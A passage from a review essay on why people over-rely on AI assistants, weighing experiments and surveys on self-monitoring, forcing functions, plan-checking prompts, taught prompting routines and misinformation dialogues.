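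Koch's review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) contains no new data but builds a wider theory on these two studies. Koch proposes that AI causes "metacognitive decoupling", in which a person's output improves much more than her understanding, she judges herself by the output, and her confidence becomes a worse guide to her competence, or at best no better. For example, an employee who has produced an excellent market analysis with an assistant may feel like a good analyst.

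The second study fits the idea that people judge themselves by their output. With ChatGPT, actual scores were 3.6 points higher and estimated scores 3.5 points higher. The study doesn't support the stronger claim that the gap between estimated and actual scores widens. Neither study tested what people understood, so the comparison between output and understanding remains a conjecture.

Koch also reviews evidence on the source of the unearned confidence. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence that an AI expressed and stayed there after the AI was gone. These results support the regulation account's claim that wording can raise confidence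 without improving discernment. That claim had so far been based on research that did not involve AI.

### Confidence, credit and blame

Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, asked whether students notice how much an assistant influences them. The 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university each worked through 24 tasks, such as solving short probability problems, interpreting graphs and judging the credibility of claims. They first answered every task alone. A third then gave a final answer without help, while the others consulted ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4) for up to three turns before deciding. Half of those with ChatGPT also answered questions about their own reasoning, which were meant to improve their monitoring. That intervention belongs with the experiments on procedures.

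Students who simply consulted ChatGPT were 76.1% confident on average, compared with 68.4% for those without it. They also got 72.4% of the tasks right, compared with 65.8% without AI, so their average confidence rose by only about one point more than their accuracy did. Higher confidence alone is therefore not evidence of poor monitoring. But these students followed 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. To catch such errors, they needed to feel less sure when ChatGPT was wrong, and overall averages don't show whether they did.

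The students learned after each task whether they had been right, but they weren't paid for accuracy. Shaw and Nave had combined feedback with payment, and their participants still followed 58% of the assistant's wrong answers. Ren's similar figure suggests that feedback alone doesn't prevent overreliance when an assistant is right most of the time. However, Ren's study had no group without feedback, and some students counted as following a wrong recommendation had probably chosen the same answer before seeing it.

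After learning the result, students rated how much it was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. They tended to credit themselves for right answers and blame ChatGPT or the task for wrong ones. Someone who does this learns less from feedback, because she blames the tool for each error and does not ask why she failed to catch it. However, the tendency was small, averaging 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Blaming ChatGPT is also sometimes fair, since it supplied the wrong answer.

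Ren's main claim, that students underestimated their reliance on ChatGPT, has weaker support. Ren compares how much students said the AI had influenced them with how often their final answers matched its recommendations, which Ren reports as 59% of tasks. But ChatGPT was right on 66.3% of tasks, the students were right on 72.4%, and they followed 62.4% of its wrong advice. Together, these figures imply that their answers matched its recommendations on at least 80% of tasks. The comparison also uses standardized scores, which only place students relative to one another and so can't show that students as a whole underestimated their reliance.

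Ren's results on AI literacy contrast with those of Fernandes and colleagues. Students who rated their AI literacy one standard deviation higher had about 19% lower odds of accepting wrong advice. The questionnaires may explain the difference, because Ren asked mostly about students' ability to evaluate outputs and spot unsupported claims, whereas the overconfident participants in the other studies claimed to understand the technology. Knowing how to examine an answer may be more useful than knowing how a language model works, although both results are correlations based on self-ratings.

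*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a larger experiment, found no sign that AI harms monitoring. It asked 704 people in five groups to predict their scores on a final test. One group had no AI, one had only an AI assistant, and the other three had an assistant plus metacognitive feedback, a reward based on effort, or both. All five groups underestimated their scores by between half a point and one point, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The AUC was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with only the assistant, which is also not a reliable difference. The AUC is undefined for anyone whose answers were all right or all wrong, so it covers only a little over half of the people in those two groups.

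People therefore don't always overrate themselves after using AI. Whether they overrate or underrate themselves probably depends on what they are judging. Fernandes and colleagues asked people about work they had just finished with an assistant, while these participants predicted a test score.

### Deciding what to hand over

People also need to monitor themselves before they see an answer, when they decide whether to do a task themselves. Fügener and colleagues studied this choice in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), before chatbots were widely used. People and an AI classified images, and in some conditions one could pass images to the other. The pair did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which images to pass to people, but not when people chose which images to pass to the AI.

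Fügener and colleagues ruled out dislike of the AI as the reason people delegated poorly. Participants seemed to welcome the help and tried to follow a sensible strategy, but they couldn't tell which images they were likely to get wrong, so they delegated the wrong ones. This is one of the clearest cases of a monitoring failure in the literature. It also poses a problem for the argument about missing procedures. The participants had a rule, but it failed because it depended on a judgement they couldn't make accurately.

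Misjudging one's own ability doesn't always lead to overreliance. According to Koch, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found in an experiment with 249 people that those who overestimated their competence tended to rely on an AI too little. The formula that Holstein and colleagues used predicts this, since someone who overrates her own chance of being right will reject advice she should have taken.

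"Overconfidence" can therefore mean two things with opposite effects. A doctor who overrates her own diagnosis may ignore a correct suggestion from an AI, but if she overrates the AI's diagnosis, she may accept an incorrect one. Supporting the regulation account of overreliance requires evidence of the second mistake, which experiments can't provide if participants rate only their own ability at a task.

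Koch describes work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people understand their own abilities and make better decisions about what to delegate, provided that the explanations showed how the AI's reasoning differed from their own. A merely fluent explanation would be more likely to give an illusion of understanding.

### What users do during a task

Confidence ratings require people to think about how sure they are, which they might not otherwise do. Records of behaviour avoid this problem, but researchers then have to infer what people were thinking.

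Fan and colleagues (2025) used such records in the study that introduced the term "metacognitive laziness". They randomly assigned 117 university students to do a writing task with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or writing analytics tools, or with no extra help. The ChatGPT group improved its essays the most, but showed no significant advantage in what it learned or could apply elsewhere. The groups also differed in how often and in what order they carried out self-regulated learning activities, but not in their intrinsic motivation after the task.

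This last result is why the study matters here. If students who regulated their work differently were just as motivated as the others, lack of motivation would be a poor explanation for the difference in regulation. But comparing two groups of about 29 students would reliably detect only a large difference in motivation, roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. Also, intrinsic motivation is interest in the task for its own sake, and a student can enjoy writing an essay but still not feel like rereading it for errors when ChatGPT has just produced a tidy revision.

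Fan and colleagues concluded only that tools like ChatGPT may encourage dependence and could trigger metacognitive laziness. Carrigan (2026) notes in *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness* that they defined the term in terms of depending on AI assistance and offloading metacognitive work to it. Carrigan finds the concept useful but is sceptical of the experiment's design.

Later authors have used the term "metacognitive laziness" more freely. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) applies it to people who stop checking because instant, fluent answers have removed the sense of difficulty that normally prompts a check. Such people aren't lazy in any ordinary sense, because they don't know there is work to avoid. A finding of "metacognitive laziness" therefore doesn't by itself favour either the motivational account or the regulation account.

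Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded behaviour in much finer detail. They had 77 people, mostly students, do three kinds of task with an assistant based on GPT-4, while a browser extension logged their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers had planted errors in the assistant's answers and told it to defend them:

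- In a survival quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness on the moon or in a desert. The assistant gave a wrong ranking with plausible reasons.
- For a summary of a 700-word scientific article, it altered 11 details. For example, the article explained that sneezing flushes out particulates, and the assistant wrote that it flushes out cells.
- For a trip to Copenhagen, it supplied 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices or places in another city.

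Participants could have caught these errors with common sense, the article and a search engine, respectively. Liu and colleagues scored how much the errors affected each person's final work. They then used software to group similar stretches of behaviour and see which were associated with high or low overreliance.

| Task | People who over-relied a lot | People who over-relied little |
|---|---|---|
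| Survival quiz | Went back to the assistant's answer for each item they ranked | Read the answer first, then ranked the items on their own |
| Article summary | Skimmed the page and pasted long passages near the end | Read the task at the start and edited particular places |
| Trip planning | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copied and pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the result |

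In the summary and trip tasks, some people spent the first few seconds scrolling through the task page without using the assistant. Nobody in the groups with high overreliance did this. Several people with low overreliance said that they had started with an idea or rough outline of their own. People who have an outline can compare the assistant's answer with it, and a mismatch can lead them to doubt even an answer that reads smoothly. The purchasing employee could not make this comparison because she had formed no view of the contract before she read its summary.

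Nine people who over-relied heavily on the assistant during the quiz paused for a long time on the task page, then typed and deleted text in the chat before adopting the assistant's ranking. Liu and colleagues interpret this as hesitation followed by trust. If they are right, these people noticed their doubts but didn't act on them, which is a failure of control rather than monitoring.

They may instead have acted on their doubts but chosen a check that couldn't work. Liu and colleagues report that hesitant users asked the assistant follow-up questions, but it had been instructed to justify its errors convincingly. One participant described discussing "some controversial points" with it before settling on a final list. Asking an assistant whether its own answer is right is a poor way to check it, as was Carla's rereading of the summary to find out what was missing from it. More motivation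 would not necessarily have helped these users, since they might only have asked the assistant more questions.

Liu and colleagues did not measure participants' confidence, however, and a pause of several seconds may come from doubt, boredom or a phone message. Reading early may reflect diligence as much as good monitoring, and diligent people would catch more errors anyway. The researchers also set the time limits so that participants would need the assistant to finish, which gave even careful people a reason to paste first and check later, if at all.

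### Who gains from using AI

If self-monitoring matters, people who are good at it should get more out of AI. Sun and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (2025), a field experiment with 250 employees of a technology consulting firm in China. They randomly assigned some employees to work with ChatGPT and compared ratings of everyone's creativity. Employees with ChatGPT were rated more creative, and the gain was mainly among those who more often used metacognitive strategies, such as planning how to approach a task, keeping track of progress and changing course when something wasn't working.

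This evidence is valuable because it comes from people's real jobs and the experiment randomly assigned who received ChatGPT. But employees came to the experiment with their own metacognitive strategies, and those who plan and review their work may also be more conscientious, more experienced or keener on their jobs, any of which could help them use a chatbot better. The experiment also measured creativity, not errors. An employee who asks for ten slogans and picks the best is using judgement, but she isn't deciding whether a statement is true. The result makes it more plausible that self-regulation affects how well people use AI, but it doesn't show that self-regulation protects them from wrong answers.

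### From poor monitoring to a missing procedure

There is good evidence that users monitor themselves poorly, at least on reasoning problems. Concluding from this that they are missing a procedure requires three further steps, and few of these experiments can support any of them.

Poor self-monitoring may have little to do with AI. People were overconfident long before chatbots existed, so only a study that includes people without AI can show that assistants add to the problem. The second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues and *Designing Against Deskilling* both included such a group, and neither found worse monitoring with AI. Ren also had a group without AI, but the study's average confidence and accuracy are weak evidence about sensitivity. A defender of the regulation account can conclude at most that AI gives an old weakness more chances to do harm, since people now receive many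 more answers that they did not work out themselves.

Second, users may monitor themselves poorly because they put in little effort. A person who pastes in a question and copies the letter of the answer hasn't read enough to form a doubt, and she has thought too little for her confidence to be a good guide. Many participants seem to have worked this way. Those in the first study by Fernandes and colleagues sent almost 12,000 messages, but after the researchers removed those that mostly repeated the problem, only about 12 per person remained for 20 problems. According to Aalto University's news item about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, stopping at one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise.

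Two results suggest that effort is not the whole explanation. People without AI had to work through every problem themselves, yet their confidence was no more informative than that of people with ChatGPT. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, rewarding effort did not reliably improve either people's predictions or their sensitivity. Fernandes and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They offered everyone in their second study a bonus for accurate estimates, and people overestimated their scores about as much as in the first study, which had no bonus. But the bonus was only 50 pence, and it gave people a reason to estimate their total score accurately, not necessarily to examine each answer. A proper test would also have offered the bonus to only half of the participants.

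Third, someone can monitor badly even when she has a procedure, as the people in the image experiment did. Her procedure can also make up for the bad monitoring, for example if she compares every summary with the original's headings. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from confidence ratings. The logs that Liu and colleagues collected are more useful because they record who read the task first or edited what they pasted, but they don't show why the others didn't.

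After their first study, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how they had used ChatGPT. About 59% described relying on it heavily, in some cases "blindly", and 13% described it as a partner. Another 22% said they had worked out their own answer and used ChatGPT to verify it. This is the nearest thing to a count of users with a checking procedure, and most participants described no such procedure. People who reported different approaches did not clearly differ in how well they judged themselves. Because they chose their own approach and described it only afterwards, this is weak evidence against the value of procedures, but it doesn't support the claim that having one improves monitoring.

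## Experiments that give users a procedure, a warning or a lesson

If people over-rely on AI because they have no procedure for checking its answers, giving them one should help more than telling them facts about AI or urging them to be careful. Some researchers have warned people that AI makes mistakes or taught them how to use it. Others have built a pause into the software or added questions that get people to reflect on an answer. A few have taught a routine that people can keep using on their own.

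Prompts built into software can reduce overreliance without teaching anyone a procedure. Suppose Ben knows how to check an AI summary but often forgets, so a program asks him to compare each summary with the original's headings before he forwards it. He notices that one summary omits a renewal clause, but he may start forgetting again when his company changes programs. His success would show that a timely reminder works, but researchers could conclude that he had learned a procedure only if he kept checking after the reminder was gone or began to check other kinds of documents too.

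### Making people stop before they accept an answer

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and similar devices to interrupt hasty judgements, such as requiring a doctor to name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first. A cognitive forcing function applies this idea to software by making users stop and think before they can see or accept an AI's answer. In 2021, a Harvard team led by Zana Buçinca tested several of these functions on 200 people recruited online. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, when the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong, people did better with forcing functions than with explanations of the suggestions, but they disliked the forcing functions.

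The ignorance account can't easily explain why forcing functions helped, because they give people no information about how AI works or where it fails. The regulation account easily explains the benefit, since people may have been able to spot the errors all along and needed only an interruption. The motivational account can also explain it, because someone who has to wait anyway saves no time by not thinking.

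The people who gained most had a high need for cognition, a personality trait that means being willing to take on demanding thought that nobody requires of them. This supports the motivational account, because a pause gives everyone the same opportunity to think, and people who dislike mental effort may sit through it without thinking. It also supports the regulation account, because people who enjoy thinking presumably had the motivation from the start but still accepted wrong answers until something interrupted them. Perhaps the pause gives people a chance to think, and motivation determines whether they use it. Ability could also matter, if people who enjoy hard thinking are better at finding the right answer once they look for it.

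Hiding an AI's suggestions can reduce overreliance without making people any better at examining them, because people can't follow a wrong suggestion they haven't seen. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports a preliminary study in which 142 people sometimes had to click to see the AI's suggestion. People with a high need for cognition clicked 52% of the time, and people with a low one only 21%. People who don't click also miss the suggestions that are right.

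Forcing functions are less useful outside the laboratory because users dislike them and can choose other software. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that doctors and lawyers may tolerate some friction, but that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. A memorized routine avoids this problem only if people are willing to use it.

### Questions about an AI's plan

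Many assistants now present a plan before they carry out a long task, which gives users a chance to catch a mistake early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help users do this. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or finding the main themes in a set of product reviews. For each task, participants saw an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which the draft repeated. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

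Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, went through whatever their group had been assigned, then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The groups differed only in the middle stage:

- The control group clicked a button marked "Proceed".
- The assumptions group picked a step of the plan and identified what the AI must have assumed in choosing it.
- The what-if group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
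- The last group answered both questions.

Participants in every group could earn a bonus for good feedback, so they all had some reason to look for errors. The assumptions group missed the fewest errors and the what-if group missed the most, and this was the only statistically reliable difference in overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but neither question reliably reduced it compared with the control group's "Proceed" button.

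They also ran a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks, but its published results contradict the raw figures. The model ranks all four groups in exactly the opposite order. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw figures, but in the model its odds of writing accurate feedback are less than half the control group's. The model also shows higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, where raw accuracy was lower. It may have counted accurate feedback as inaccurate and vice versa. If so, the assumptions question more than halved the odds of a mistake compared with the control group, which would be good evidence for prompts of this kind.

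In either case, the contrast between the two questions suggests that what people think about during a pause matters too. Both questions made people stop and think about the plan, so people should have done about equally well with either one if a pause were all they needed. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. The assumptions question led this person back to a step of the plan that assumed information missing from the source document. Another participant said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

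However, the assumptions question also gave people more help. An AI model had written possible assumptions for each step, and participants could choose from these or write their own, whereas the what-if question used a general template. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from hints about the particular plan, which people couldn't use on another task.

Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but people who answered both did not reliably miss fewer errors than the control group. The questions appeared with every task, so the experiment can't show whether people would have asked themselves similar questions once they stopped appearing.

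Research on students has a similar gap. *Generative AI, Cognitive Offloading, and Learner Agency in Higher Education* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 123 studies of AI in universities. It describes one in which students' regulation of their own learning could decline when they used AI without metacognitive support. With support, students used better strategies and evaluated themselves more. The comparison doesn't show whether students can later manage without the support. Wang and colleagues also warn that most of the evidence in this field is not causal.

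### Making users form a view first

The purchasing employee forwarded a faulty summary partly because she had formed no view of the contract before reading the summary. Su, Rimell and colleagues (*Who Thinks First?*, 2026) tested an assistant that addresses this problem by writing nothing until the user has done some thinking. They also gave people a second task without AI to see whether any benefit outlasted the restriction.

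In one experiment, 398 people were asked to write an essay about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot that would write text on request. In the "engage-to-unlock" group, the assistant began as a tutor that would discuss the essay but not write it. It offered to write text only after the user's draft stated a position and gave at least one argument for it. A "time-matched" group had the same two-stage assistant, but each person's assistant unlocked after the same delay as for someone in the engage-to-unlock group, regardless of what the person had written. This was meant to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting.

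Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same four sources. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions that it didn't support.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-unlock | Time-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Messages sent to the AI | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
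| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |

The engage-to-unlock group judged the passages almost five minutes faster than the ordinary chatbot group, but no more accurately. Overall accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups, and the differences could be due to chance. When the engage-to-unlock group noticed a flaw, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary chatbot group. But they did not find reliably more flaws, so they would probably have let through about as many false statements.

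Su and colleagues suggest that people who had to think about the sources while writing had less left to work out when they judged the passages. But the group without AI did all of their own thinking and still took 21 minutes, which makes this explanation less plausible. Another possibility is that people had a rough limit on how long they would spend on the whole session. The engage-to-unlock and ordinary chatbot groups both took about 45 minutes in total, so those who had spent longer on the essay may have hurried through the passages. If so, it did not make them less accurate.

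The time-matched group shows that a delay doesn't guarantee any thinking. Of the 60 members whose assistant unlocked, only 22 had written a position and a supporting argument by then, and 16 had written nothing. The engage-to-unlock group judged the passages about three minutes faster than the time-matched group. But Su and colleagues recruited the time-matched group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a faulty timer kept the assistant locked for 14 of the group's 94 members when it should have opened.

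The tutor may also have had more effect than the lock on text generation. Even after the engage-to-unlock assistant offered to write text, fewer than half of its users ever asked it to, and they sent about four-fifths of their messages to the tutor. An experiment that gave people both the tutor and text generation from the start would help separate the tutor's effect from the lock's.

Participants could have done the second task without using a procedure that would help them elsewhere. The passages were about sources they had just written about, so remembering those sources would have helped with this task but not, for example, with a contract they had never seen. Su and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects would persist or transfer.

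Making people wait for AI help may also be wrong for some jobs. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee in which early AI help improved people's critical thinking when time was short but could impair it when they had enough time. Having to wait might therefore help an employee who has a whole afternoon to work on a contract, but hurt one who has ten minutes.

### A warning that people already know

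ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes. *Mind Over Machine* (Schneider and Kharlamova, 2025) reports a pilot study in which people took longer to respond, and did more to regulate their own work, when this warning was more prominent. The researchers varied how visible the warning was without changing what people could learn from it. It therefore seems to have worked more as a reminder than as a lesson, which favours the regulation account over the ignorance account.

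But longer response times don't mean that people accept fewer wrong answers, and a notice on every answer doesn't help them choose which ones to check.

### Teaching a routine

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, provide better evidence on whether instruction lasts, because they tested students again about six weeks after a lesson. The students were taking an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga. The lesson was about asking a chatbot for help in a way that teaches something, instead of asking it for the solution. A good request has six parts:

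1. the role the AI should play, such as a patient tutor
2. the student's level
3. the problem, including any code or error message
4. what the student finds difficult
5. what the AI must not give away
6. how it should teach, for example with hints or a worked example

Xiao and colleagues randomly assigned students to four versions of the lesson, which differed in how much the students had to do. They scored each student's requests by how fully those requests included the six parts. The average score before the lesson was about 24%. The table shows each group's gain in percentage points among the 431 students who completed every stage.

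| Version of the lesson | Typical length | Gain straight afterwards | Gain after six weeks | Final exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 1 minute | 8 | 6 | 67% |
| Reading worked examples | 3 minutes | 39 | 15 | 71% |
| Choosing each part from three options | 11 minutes | 45 | 17 | 69% |
| Choosing each part, then writing it with feedback | 37 minutes | 51 | 24 | 71% |

The reminder told students to use AI as a tutor and not as a shortcut, and cited evidence that unguided use can harm learning. That evidence came from a trial in which students who had used an unrestricted AI tutor did 17% worse on later maths tests taken without it. The other three versions taught a procedure, and students who had practised it were still 18 points ahead of the reminder group on a test six weeks later. The test was on paper, without AI, and covered a database topic that the course hadn't.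 Students therefore retained part of the routine without software prompts and applied it to new material.

All three groups that learned the routine later lost more than half of their initial gain. Students who had only read worked examples had gained 48 points on specifying the AI's role, but kept 5 of them. The students may have forgotten a little less than these figures suggest, because they took the first two tests at home, where they could use a chatbot, and the last one by hand as an optional extra in their final exam.

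These results support the regulation account less strongly than they seem to. In the delayed test, students had to write a request that would help someone learn, so the instructions supplied the cue. Ben would do well on a test like that and still forget to check his next summary. The only evidence of what students did without being asked is their own reports. Every group reported using AI for learning in this way more than once a week on average, and students who had practised the routine reported doing so no more often than those who had read two sentences.

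The scoring also favoured the longer lessons, since students earned points for including the parts that those lessons taught. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this but note that students never saw the scoring scheme. The reminder group's small gain could have come from several weeks of ordinary experience rather than the reminder, because students took the first test in week 1 and had the lesson in week 8, and there was no group without instruction for comparison.

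Better requests did not lead to reliably better exam results. The study could have missed a difference of a few points, but a large one is unlikely. It did not measure whether students accepted wrong answers from AI, which they could do even after writing an excellent request.

In the Harvard experiment, forcing functions helped people with a high need for cognition most, whereas the gains from this lesson did not vary reliably with that trait. A taught routine might therefore help people who would sit through a pause without thinking. But the lesson was a compulsory part of the course, and Xiao and colleagues did not design the study to detect such differences.

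### Learning more and still accepting wrong answers

Buçinca and colleagues found evidence against an assumption many researchers have made, that people over-rely on AI because they don't engage mentally with what it tells them. If those researchers are right, whatever makes people think harder should help them learn more and accept fewer wrong answers.

The participants read about fictional characters and chose which of two sets of exercises would suit each one. A simulated AI made suggestions on some of the questions, and more than a quarter of its suggestions were wrong. Participants also answered questions without AI before and after this stage, to measure what they had learned. In the first experiment, which had 316 participants, those who followed many wrong suggestions learned about as much as those who followed few (the correlation between overreliance and learning was 0.008).

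In a second experiment, with 964 people, some participants saw a recommendation with an explanation, while others saw only an explanation and had to draw their own conclusion. Among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw only the explanation learned more but also over-relied more.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that some people think about a misleading explanation and still find it plausible. When the simulated AI was wrong, its explanations contained facts that were true but irrelevant. For example, an explanation might state that Pilates improves flexibility, which is a poor reason to recommend it to someone who mainly wants to build endurance. A person who thinks carefully about this fact may learn something about Pilates and still make the wrong choice.

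This is a problem for any version of the regulation account that treats overreliance as only a lack of thought. Like Carla, who reread the summary looking for a clause that wasn't in it, these people put in effort that could not have exposed the error. A useful procedure would have had them consider the character's goals before the explanation. Telling people to think carefully about the AI's reasoning might even make things worse when that reasoning is persuasive.

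The first experiment based each person's overreliance score on at most six wrong suggestions and their learning score on only six questions after the AI stage, and such rough measures could have hidden a real correlation. The second experiment found no reliable difference in learning across all six kinds of help, so the advantage of explanations alone needs replication.

Participants were most accurate when helped by software that had learned from earlier participants' answers which kind of assistance to give and when. The software often withheld advice when the AI was wrong. This improved people's decisions, but it did not make them reliably better at later questions without AI. Their overreliance could fall because the software showed them wrong advice less often, with no change in how they monitored their own thinking. To do this outside an experiment, software would need a way to detect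 when its advice was likely to be wrong.

### Corrected beliefs without a lasting skill

An assistant could also teach people to check claims by showing them how. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested this with 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot, which searched the web for evidence and argued for the correct answer. Afterwards they judged the same items again, then judged new ones without help.

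Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, but participants did not become better at judging news by themselves. Their accuracy on the items they judged at the start of each session, before using the AI, was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on the new items they judged at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

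The larger fall, in judgements made at the end of each session, has attracted more attention, but the judgements made at the start are a better test of lasting skill. The end-of-session judgements came straight after several long conversations, so tiredness or a temporary habit of leaving the work to the AI could have affected them. Because the experiment had no group that never used AI, it can't show that the conversations caused either decline, but the results don't suggest that they built a skill either.

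These participants had about a dozen conversations in which a chatbot could show them how to check a story, for example by comparing it with other sources or looking for odd shadows in a picture. Watching or reading about these checks apparently didn't give them a procedure they could use on their own. The chatbot was usually right, so they had little reason to practise disagreeing with it.

In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot more often asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes without help at the start of sessions, while people whose chatbot gave away the answer immediately tended to be worse. During the conversations, however, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy. If the pattern is real, the style of help that gives the best results during a conversation may teach people the least. But Rani and colleagues did not assign people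 to different styles, and a chatbot may ask more questions of someone who already gives thoughtful replies.

### Procedures, incentives and information compared

None of these experiments gives a procedure, an incentive and information to separate groups and compares how many wrong answers each group accepts. None of them teaches users if-then rules like those Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose, then tests later whether users still follow them.

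Xiao and colleagues came closest to comparing a procedure with information, but they offered no incentives and did not measure overreliance. *Designing Against Deskilling* came closest to comparing an incentive with help in monitoring, but the help was feedback on how people were doing, without guidance on when to check or what to look for.

The sizes of the effects can't be compared across experiments because the researchers measured different things. Xiao and colleagues scored the wording of requests, Su and colleagues measured the speed and accuracy of later judgements, and Ghosh and colleagues counted missed errors in plans. The results therefore can't show whether Shaw and Nave's combination of payment and feedback had a larger effect than a lesson that raised scores for writing requests by 24 points.

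## Surveys and reports of everyday use

Most of the experiments were short, and researchers chose the tasks. Surveys cover months of ordinary use and can show whether people who over-rely on AI differ from others in self-regulation, motivation, AI literacy or ethical attitude. None of the surveys discussed here measured all four in the same people, so none could compare all four directly. Impulsivity, the benefits people expect from AI and self-rated literacy each strongly predict over-reliance in at least one survey, while experience with AI seems to offer little protection against it. Nearly all of these results come from people's descriptions of their own behaviour rather than counts of the wrong answers they accepted.

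Most of the researchers report standardized coefficients. For example, a coefficient of 0.40 between impulsivity and dependency on AI means that a person one standard deviation more impulsive tends to score 0.40 standard deviations higher on dependency than someone similar on the other traits in the model.

### Clear goals, perseverance and monitoring

Galindo-Domínguez and colleagues studied 404 education students in Spain, whose average age was 20. The University of the Basque Country's *Self-regulation is key to lowering overconfidence in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the "paradox" in their paper's title. Perseverance and learning from mistakes, both parts of self-regulation, went with less overreliance. Having clear goals is also part of self-regulation, but students with clearer goals tended to trust AI more, apparently because they used it to reach those goals faster.

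A single score for self-regulation could therefore hide links in opposite directions. Learning from mistakes involves monitoring, but perseverance is mostly a willingness to keep trying, so the link between perseverance and overreliance supports the motivational account at least as well as the regulation account. The university reports only the direction of these links, and they may be weak.

Guo and Dong (2026), in *University students' overreliance on generative AI feedback in the learning process*, looked at monitoring more directly. They surveyed 600 undergraduates at Ningbo University in China who had used tools such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT for their studies. The students rated how mentally demanding their work was, how much of it they handed to AI and how much they relied on its feedback. One statement about overreliance was "I usually accept GAI [generative AI] feedback without carefully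 checking whether it is correct". The average answer was 3.99 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Guo and Dong then divided the students by their response to one statement about monitoring: "Before accepting GAI feedback, I usually evaluate whether it matches my own understanding." The 291 students who answered 1 or 2 formed the low-monitoring group, and the other 309, including everyone who gave the middle answer, formed the high-monitoring group. In both groups, students who found their work more demanding relied more on AI feedback. Offloading accounted for part of this link. Students under more mental load handed more work to AI, and those who handed over more also over-relied more.

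| Link between mental load and overreliance | Low monitoring | High monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Through offloading | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Guo and Dong suggest that students who monitor little turn straight to AI feedback when work gets hard, while the others are more deliberate about what they offload. But adding their figures gives almost the same total for each group. Guo and Dong did not test whether the groups differed, and judging by their standard errors, chance could easily explain the differences. They also don't report which group over-relied more, the comparison that matters most for the regulation account.

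Links as strong as 0.90 are suspiciously strong. A single underlying factor accounted for 51% of the variation in students' answers about load, offloading and overreliance. Many of these answers may therefore have reflected one general attitude to studying with AI.

### Experience is not the same as knowledge

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. Students who used AI more in their coursework reported much less reflection, which includes noticing gaps in one's own understanding (a coefficient of −0.66), and less critical thinking (−0.41). These links did not differ reliably between students early and late in their degrees, or between students with more and less experience of AI. If people over-rely on AI because they don't know where it fails, more experience should weaken the links.

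Students who enjoyed technology, were comfortable with its risks or felt sure of their computer skills tended to use AI more and, through this heavier use, to report slightly less reflection. The coefficients were −0.11 for enjoyment, −0.15 for comfort with risk and −0.17 for confidence. In the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overrated their own performance more.

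This is only modest evidence against the ignorance account. Someone can use a chatbot every day for two years without learning where it fails, especially if she never checks its answers. Choudhuri and colleagues also measured habits of thinking, not acceptance of wrong answers. In their model, heavy use causes low reflection, whereas in the regulation account, low reflection contributes to careless use. A survey taken at one time is consistent with either direction. Some of the published figures also conflict. For example, the coefficient linking AI use to students' need to understand their subject is −0.21, but its confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.34.

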